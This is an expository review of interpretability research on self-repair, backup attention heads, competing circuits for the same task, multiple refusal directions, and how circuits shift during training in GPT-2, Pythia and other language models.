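Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Disabling the three they knew of had hardly hurt the model's performance, so they searched again for heads that wrote directly to the logits, and labelled the eight strongest "backup" heads. These heads were already active in the intact model, where four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

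Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair in GPT-2 was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues also found self-repair in a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

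"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The experiment ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, by replacing their activations with activations from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this effect after the monster that grew new heads. It also reports that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer stops promoting that answer.

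A toy model in the paper shows why these two responses should be distinguished. Suppose component A normally adds u to the logit. In one version, component B adds nothing while A works and adds u when A fails. In the other, B always subtracts whatever A adds. Ablating A doesn't change the output in either version, so its total effect is zero in both. But the output stays at u in the first version, where B provides a second route to the answer, and at zero in the second, which has no such route.

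The best-known figure from this work, that the network restores about 70% of the loss, applies only to the middle layers. It combines two responses, attention layers contributing more and MLPs subtracting less, so it should not be attributed to attention layers alone. The paper also reports that compensation explains 92% of the variance in later layers' responses at layer 23 of 32. This measures how closely the response tracks the lost contribution, not how much of that contribution is restored, and nearly all of the response at that layer comes from the MLPs. In every layer after the 13th, compensation was incomplete on average.

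### Opposition and rescaling

Head 10.7, one of the two heads that make the right answer less likely in the IOI circuit, has a more general function. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that token less likely. This mechanism, copy suppression, explained 76.9% of the head's impact. It also causes self-repair, because ablating an overconfident copying head leaves less for head 10.7 to suppress. The paper attributed 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to copy suppression.

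Rushing and Nanda found similar opposition in single MLP neurons. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7 by the formula. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most for one head replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where the head was most active. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

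Some self-repair involves no component that handles the task at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. An ablation usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change when no other component responds:

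change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose, for illustration, that the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in the logit is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The rescaling does little to preserve the model's choice, however, because it also enlarges the logits of wrong answers. A lead of 3 over the nearest rival would grow by only 0.06.

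Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores about 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise readers to treat it as a rough indication. LayerNorm's response also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on every token when they set the head's output to zero, but on 91% of tokens when they replaced it with the head's output on other text.

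They also looked beyond special tasks by ablating individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that there was unlikely to be a single clear explanation for self-repair.

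Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation for part of the effect. On this "iterative inference" view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. If a name mover has already supplied the name, later heads do less to add it. If the name mover fails, the stream still contains the signal that the sentence needs a name, and the next capable head supplies it. Two observations support this view. The backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even without ablation. They also begin to do so in the IOI task when an experimenter gives them the stream that the name movers normally read. As evidence against the view, Rushing and Nanda note that heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

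### Finding a backup before it is needed

An auditor who inspects only the intact model may overlook a backup that does little until something else fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the IOI circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, the intact model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28. But removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together had an effect 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. If the heads had worked independently, the ratio would have been 1.

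Their method gives every other head a score:

score = size of the head's effect after the name movers are gone − size of its effect in the intact model

A head's effect is the average squared change in the logits when it is ablated, with more weight given to tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. The head's score is its effect after another component is removed minus its effect before. A head that matters equally in both cases scores about zero, as does a head that matters in neither, while a backup head scores highly because its effect grows.

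They also prove that some common measurements can't find a backup that is completely dormant. The proof builds a small example in which the answer's strength is:

q + (1 − q) × b

In a model with a main route to the answer and a backup, let q be 1 when the main route works and 0 when it fails, and let b be the backup's activation, normally 1. When q is 1, the answer's strength is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect and the output's gradient with respect to b is zero. A third component that also has an activation of 1 but no connection to the answer gives exactly the same readings. When q is 0, the answer's strength equals b, so removing the backup destroys the answer.

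The proof covers any score that relies only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. It doesn't cover measures that compare components with one another. The intact model also still contains a trace of the backup, since someone who could read the formula from the weights would see b in it.

The test on GPT-2 small was to pick out the eight known backups from the 141 heads other than the name movers. Conditional co-ablation had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.941, which is the chance that it ranks a random backup above a random other head. Guessing would give 0.5. The best of the standard scores for the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring each head's effect only after the removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758.

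Two controls suggest that the method detects a specific effect of removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups (a score of 0.40). Rescaling did not explain the result either, because holding LayerNorm's divisors fixed raised the original score to 0.983.

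However, a simpler method did almost as well, scoring 0.93. It looks for heads that tend to be active together, without removing the name movers first. The real backups therefore seem much easier to find than the perfectly dormant one in the proof. Gong and colleagues respond that removing the heads chosen this way matches the effect of removing the backups less well. But in that test, randomly chosen heads came almost as close on the margin as the heads chosen by their own method, though removing the random heads changed the model's other predictions more.

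The most direct evidence that the backups compensate comes from freezing them. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't contribute more than usual. The margin fell by a further 0.57, but about 1.7 of the original 2.57 remained, so the backups' increased contribution can't be the only reason the model still does the task. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered the margin by 0.90, which suggests that the original list of backups was incomplete.

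The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads, the score agreed with the amount of repair each head actually did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method chose to a circuit of induction heads always improved it more than adding random heads, but in three of those models, adding the next-strongest induction heads worked better than the method's choices. The method also needs someone to say which components to remove first, so an auditor can use it to find a backup only if they already know the main route.

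### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree with the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component, and that the ablation only releases them.

They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal instead of simply deleting it.

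The dose λ measures where a replacement value lies relative to the core's normal values on the two statements:

λ = (replacement value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

In a made-up example, a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3.

| What the experimenter inserts | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
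| The neuron's normal value | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The value from the partner statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes the signal that separates true from false. Setting it to zero reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average, but not on every prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues applied the same analysis to GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, since an ablation that looks uniform changes the signal by a different amount on each prompt, but nobody has yet shown that it does so on ordinary text.

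For each later neuron or direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1, the results lay close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its coupling to the core. A direction with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. In the intact model (λ = 1), the neuron contributes −1.06, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and reversed cases might think that the neuron had begun compensating for the change in the core.

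Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 later directions they studied follow this law, made up of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The test was loose, because a direction passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fitted it badly. In a separate check, they used the line to predict the results at doses of +½ and −½, which they had left out of the fit. It captured 65% to 91% of the variance in each model, but a curve through the same three points, or a simple interpolation between neighbouring doses, predicted those results better. They acknowledge that the data do not establish that the response follows a straight line. The data do show that the response is smooth and roughly proportional, with little sign of a backup that stays off until the core has nearly failed.

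The weights also partly predict the size of γ. Directions whose input weights align with the core's output tend to have a stronger coupling, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The weights did not predict the sign of γ, so telling a counterweight from a relay still requires an intervention.

Researchers varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the IOI circuit and measured ten heads in the next two layers. Seven responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for head 10.7, the copy-suppression head. The next was −0.13, for a backup head. Two other heads that the paper lists as backups did not measurably respond.

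These results cover true-or-false verdicts at a single answer position, plus ten heads in one small model. For the verdict task, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights is not evidence about networks in general. Outside the range from −1 to +1, the responses level off and a straight line no longer fits them. Nobody knows whether the law holds when a model writes long answers, the setting where most safety claims apply.

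### Is a backup a second realizer?

If compensation happens only because other components stop counteracting the one that was removed, then the "backup" was part of the original mechanism, and ablation never causes new components to take over the function. This explanation is right for some components and doubtful for others.

In the cases of the Gemma neuron and copy suppression, the network compensates because a component subtracts less from the output. This preserves the output only if something else is producing it. The Gemma neuron still works slightly against the right verdict when the core is neutral, so it can't be a second source of that verdict. The core and its counterweights are better described as one mechanism with negative feedback. A claim about the core's contribution is then incomplete unless it states whether the counterweights were free to respond. Wang and colleagues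 found that interfering with the two negative heads in the IOI circuit increased the model's preference for the right name. An edit that damaged a counterweight to a harmful behaviour could similarly make the behaviour stronger.

The backup heads are a harder case. Gong and colleagues measured the heads' combined direct contribution to the right name as +0.57 in the intact model and +1.68 after ablating the name movers, so as a group they already helped before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues would still call a head like this a counterweight, because the term depends only on the slope, but "opposition" is a misleading word for a head that supports the right answer throughout.

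The straight line also can't show whether a component is a dormant backup or a released brake. In Gong and colleagues' toy example, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is zero when the main route works and rises in a straight line as it fails. A component can therefore obey the affine law perfectly and still be a backup that supplies the whole answer when the main route is gone. Unlike a released brake, a backup supports the answer once the main signal is neutral. The value of "own" measures that support, so it deserves more attention than the slope.

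The weights of a frozen network fix all its responses in advance, including that of a backup that stays off until it is needed. So it also doesn't help much to say that the coupling existed before the ablation. Calling compensation "standing" describes the shape of the response, but any spare route through the network existed before the ablation too.

Evidence from another model suggests that both processes can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. Copy suppression weakened almost to nothing, while the backup heads' contribution grew. The experimenters then left the retrieval heads in place but blocked their output from directly reaching certain later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads' contribution no longer grew. The two responses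 therefore depend on different paths through the network, at least in this small model, which makes a single explanation of self-repair less likely.

The backup heads can be counted as a second mechanism that performs the same function or as extra parts of the first, depending on where one draws the mechanism's boundary. Either way, GPT-2 small does not need its three name movers to do the task.

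### A task without a compact backup

Self-repair is common, but Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup and did not find one. Their paper, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, examines how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

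In each model, a set of connections restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This set made up 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. A much smaller core was necessary. Disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 10% of the difference in every model, and no other tested set of 20 did nearly as much damage. In Qwen, for example, the most harmful alternative left 58%.

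They then deleted the whole circuit and ran the same search on what remained. The best replacement restored less than 0.05% of the difference in any of the four models. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best replacement restored 1.6% to 5.6%. This is the opposite of what happened with the name movers, and it supports the claim that these models need those connections for this task.

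Punzo and colleagues say they have not ruled out every backup. One could be spread over a much larger part of the network, or appear only with different sentences or a different measure of success. The two experiments also differ in what they removed. Wang and colleagues disabled heads that do the last step of the IOI task, which left all the information those heads use available to later heads. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP. Cutting a connection that early probably deprives any later backup of the information it would need. The result shows that the models have no compact way around the whole circuit, but one of its later steps could still have a substitute.

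Components near the input may be easier to prove necessary for this reason, but they are also less likely to be specific to one behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the indirect object identification (IOI) task well when they removed any one MLP except the first. A developer who disabled the first MLP to remove one capability would probably damage many others.

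## Does each task have one circuit?

In self-repair experiments, researchers damage a known circuit and look for whatever makes up for the loss. They can also leave the circuit intact and search the same checkpoint for a different one that does the task equally well. If they find one, "this is the circuit for the task" is too strong a claim, even about a single frozen set of weights. Researchers have found such circuits in several recent searches, but they disagree about what a second circuit means.

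### Every explanation of a very small network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly.

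They also looked for explanations of what each circuit computes. An explanation had to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations and those of the neurons feeding into it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 explanations each. One neuron can fit two labels. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do.

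Claims about which algorithm a network uses have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched a network for neurons that matched their intermediate steps, meaning that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the step. They found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

These counts are high partly because the rules were lenient. A circuit did not have to be minimal, so adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produced another perfect circuit. But double counting would have to be extensive to turn one circuit into 85. The two algorithms are also different procedures, although the OR and AND labels in the example could be read as rough descriptions of the same sum.

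The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they use the same parts for many tasks. However, the reduction levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

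### Searching GPT-2 for a second circuit

A language model has too many possible circuits to check them all, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed a search that avoids the circuits it has already found. In their paper, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a circuit is a set of edges, and an edge is the connection from one component to a later one that reads its output. An experimenter can cut a single edge from a head by subtracting the head's output from what one later component reads, while leaving that output in place for all the others. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges when counted this way.

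The search gives each edge an adjustable score, which a function σ converts into a number between 0 and 1. The higher this number, the more likely the search is to keep the edge. It then adjusts all the scores to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap

The fidelity term is small if the chosen edges do the task when every other edge carries zero. The sparsity term is small if there are few chosen edges, and the completeness term is small if the rest of the model fails at the task without them. Earlier work had used these three terms. Chen and colleagues added the fourth:

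overlap = (1/|E|) × sum of σ(score of e) over every edge e in the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the total number of edges, and each λ sets the weight of its term. The search can still reuse an edge from the earlier circuit, but doing so adds a penalty.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Each circuit, run alone, scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. For eight other tasks, the search found pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11%. Without the penalty, two IOI searches from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, so the penalty exaggerates a difference that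 was already large.

The two IOI circuits are much more alike in their components, which overlap by 64%. But each circuit includes about 70% of the model's components, so random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. The experiment therefore undermines claims about how the components are connected, but provides only weak evidence either way about which heads matter.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on what counts as success. With a different search method, circuits that only had to rank the right name above the wrong one overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Chen and colleagues think the stricter target makes the method look more stable than it is. But a looser target accepts circuits that reproduce less of what the model does, so the stricter one seems better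 for a safety claim.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 edges out of 30. If there are fewer distinguishable effects on the logits than choices, at least two choices must have nearly the same effect. With enough choices, some of these pairs will have few edges in common.

The argument is suggestive, but it depends on strong assumptions. It treats the effects of edges as approximately additive and leaves out LayerNorm. It shows that two circuits agree with each other but has to assume that they also agree with the full model. Each additional prompt multiplies the number of distinguishable effects, so the argument is weaker for circuits that have to work on many prompts.

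### Does the intact model use both circuits?

A circuit that works in isolation is not necessarily the one the intact model uses. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which they describe as largely inactive until something fails. The circuits are active in the sense that every edge carries some signal in every run, but it is less clear that each circuit produces the answer, and some of the paper's results suggest that not all of them do.

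When Chen and colleagues removed the first IOI circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, so if the second circuit were an independent route, the model should have done much better. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or perhaps the second works only when the other edges are inactive. Either way, the model does not have two independent routes to the answer. The completeness term also favors circuits whose removal ruins performance, so the search would tend to miss an independent pair.

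Chen and colleagues found an even smaller circuit, with three edges running from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. On their own, these edges got 86.7% of the IOI sentences right, even though head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which works against the right answer in the intact model. This probably happens because the three edges determine what the head reads from each word but not where it attends, so it attends equally to every word. It then lowers the logit of each name every time the name appears, and "John" appears twice, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. This is a valid way to do the task, but there is no reason to think that GPT-2 normally does it this way.

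Removing any one of the same three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that none is indispensable. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%. These results are puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so removing one should already have broken it, and because 31% accuracy implies that the damaged model usually ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

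Chen and colleagues could not find a good circuit for the whole task that avoided all three edges, but they did find some after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. If every sentence in a group has the form "Mary and John … John", though, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name repeats. These alternatives may be circuits for an easier task.

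Many circuit diagrams for the IOI task would pass the usual tests, so these tests cannot single out one circuit. Researchers still don't know whether GPT-2 small has two complete mechanisms for the task.

### Different connections, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) In their copying task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of it again, and has to continue it. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Using three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they obtained 75 circuits.

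In the largest model, most of the variation in the circuits' edges came from repeating the search on new prompts. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by only 36.6% on average, which made them seem to specialize in rare or common words, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%.

The circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own bands and 86% on the others. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function.

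There is one exception that the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, and the pattern did not appear in a second task about subject–verb agreement. Still, anyone who tested the common-word circuits only on common words would have overestimated how well they account for the model.

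In another transfer test, Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges specific to one band. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks. In all five models, the improvement equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit, although they report elsewhere in the paper that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included some that several bands shared, which would be expected to transfer.

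A looser definition of the core supports component-level claims. In the four models above 70 million parameters, including edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. The strict core also contained a disproportionate share of the heads known to do copying, such as previous-token heads. So repeated searches find some of the same parts, even though the strict core alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model.

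Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. They chose the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the model, where the stream probably already holds the answer. The result therefore shows that the models store the answer in a common format, but it is less informative about the earlier steps.

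Makou and colleagues tested whether the method could detect real specialization, since a method that couldn't would report phantom specialization everywhere. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized pairing after the other. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits the search found in these models overlapped by 21% between the two rules, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

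Makou and colleagues consider their results consistent with a model having several independent pathways, but they do not claim to have shown that such pathways exist. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy on the copying task to less than half a percent. This counts against the most extreme possibility, that a complete second pathway exists outside the circuit, because such a pathway should have kept working.

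They also found that a common way of scoring circuits can be very misleading. Many studies select certain edges but keep every outgoing connection of the components involved. In the largest Pythia model, scoring the strict core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A claim that certain components are sufficient can therefore be true even when a claim about the connections between them is badly wrong. A circuit claim needs to specify which parts of the network the experimenter left active.

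### Heads recur, neurons specialize

Large and small components show the same trade-off between stability and precision. Li and Subramani found the most important tenth of a model's components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and measured how much of each prompt's circuit recurred in at least half the prompts. They did this with two methods of estimating importance.

| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
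|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The first row partly supports component-level claims. A head or MLP that matters for one addition problem will probably matter for the next. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur from one prompt to another. A small test with sparse autoencoder features in another model gave results similar to those for neurons.

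Addition was an exception. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks. A component-level claim can therefore be both stable and fairly specific, but researchers have to check this for each task.

The circuits found depended more on the method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits of heads and MLPs that overlapped by only 23%, while one of the methods found circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56%. An auditor should therefore check whether a second method finds the same circuit before relying on a claim about "the addition circuit".

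The separate subsets of neurons that Yavuz found for two-step questions show a different kind of non-uniqueness. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a simpler question about who the main character is, the models preferred "Simba" to the right answer, "Scar". Where this kind of replacement worked, separate subsets existed for 3 of 10 questions in a Qwen model, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model.

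Yavuz found that there can be several separate places from which to overturn an answer. This is not evidence that the models had two ways to reach the right answer, because interfering in either of two places can break a computation that needs both, as with an AND gate.

Such places were more common when the model was less confident. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a smaller change can overturn a narrow lead. If it holds for refusals, protecting one group of neurons would do little to preserve a refusal that only narrowly beats a harmful answer.

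### One refusal direction or several?

Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to safety methods that act on directions in activation space. In the best-known example, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models, which would make refusal an unusually simple target for a component-level claim.

A later paper, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), reports several directions that affect refusal independently, meaning that removing one barely changes how strongly the others are present. Intervening on each of them made models comply with harmful requests more often than intervening on a random direction did. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects, either because each new direction had to satisfy more constraints or because a model has only a limited number of them. The paper concludes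 that several independent mechanisms mediate refusal. That may be right, but the objection to isolated circuits partly applies here too, since a direction that changes refusal when experimenters manipulate it may not be one the model normally relies on.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and related kinds had more similar directions. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing when it should and refusing harmless requests. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this happened because all the kinds shared a core of refusal features, while category-specific features mainly affected the style of the refusal.

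This resembles the copying circuits, where structures that looked different had similar effects, so it may not matter much which direction a developer uses if they only want more refusals. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that refusal depends on a single direction. A monitor that tracks one refusal direction could miss other kinds of refusal, and a developer who protects one direction against tampering may leave others exposed.

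## Does the algorithm stay the same when the components change?

Developers often train a deployed model further, fine-tune it for new uses or replace it with a larger one, and any of these changes can move a function from one component to another. If the steps of the computation stay the same, an algorithmic claim about the old model may hold for the new one even if a claim about specific attention heads does not.

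### Heads that join and leave a circuit

Until 2024, most circuit research examined language models only at the end of training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head that had continued sequences (predicting "Friday" after "Thursday") lost that role just as a head six layers later took it up. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads stayed roughly level.

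To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the model does the IOI task at the end of training. They then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. They used path patching, which alters what one set of heads sends to a later stage and leaves that stage's other inputs alone:

importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads assigned to it / effect of ablating everything that could feed the same stage

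Suppose disrupting everything the name movers receive lowers the logit difference by 2, and disrupting only what they receive from the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.4. The S-inhibition step then scores 70%. The researchers reselected the heads at each checkpoint based on what each head did, so a step could keep its score even if every head in it had been replaced.

Once all the types of head had appeared, the scores stayed fairly steady in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This supports the claim that the main steps persisted. But with a score of 50%, another route could matter just as much, and the measure would not reveal a change in how that route works.

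The models also differed in some steps. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, but the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 small, but they help in the Pythia models because they suppress the name that occurs most often.

### The agreement circuit

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked a simpler task in more detail. The model has to prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They studied Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M that started from different random seeds. The models learned the task within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The ten runs had a median accuracy of 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training.

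None of the eleven models had the same three most important heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. Yao and colleagues scored each head on necessity (how much of the model's preference disappears when they mean-ablate it) and sufficiency (how far the preference shifts when they insert the head's output from the other sentence), and kept the lower score. In Pythia-1B, three heads did most of the work:

| Head | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 143,000 |
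|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.7 | 49.4% | 42.8% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| 15.2 | 30.7% | 18.0% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| 13.7 | under 4% | 21.6% | 41.1% | 67.1% |

A monitor attached to head 15.7 at step 2,000 would have been tracking a nearly irrelevant head by the end of training, and the model's accuracy would have shown little sign of the change. The most important head changed in Pythia-1B and in six of the ten smaller runs, but not in the other four.

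The neurons that detect whether the subject is plural were more stable than the heads. In Pythia-1B at step 18,000, 21 of them were enough to pass a 50% threshold for both necessity and sufficiency, and 18 of these were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. As head 13.7 took over, the neurons began to send their signal through it. Neurons can therefore outlast heads during training, even though heads recur more from one prompt to the next.

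Even this stability failed in two runs where training had temporarily gone badly wrong. In one of them, the final set contained none of the 12 neurons that had been sufficient at step 50,000, yet the model was no worse at making verbs agree.

Yao and colleagues describe the algorithm in three steps: recognize the subject's number, carry it to the position before the verb, and choose the matching verb form. These steps seem to describe the models throughout training, but almost any solution would need them. A more specific description would not have stayed accurate, because the source of the number changed. Early in training, head 15.7 took the number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end, head 13.7 took a substantial part of it from the preposition, so some of the information passed through an intermediate word.

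Similar heads may keep forming because they help predict so much of the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models after removing or repeating the text that most influenced induction heads. This changed how quickly the heads formed, but their final scores were comparable.

### One algorithm in three model families

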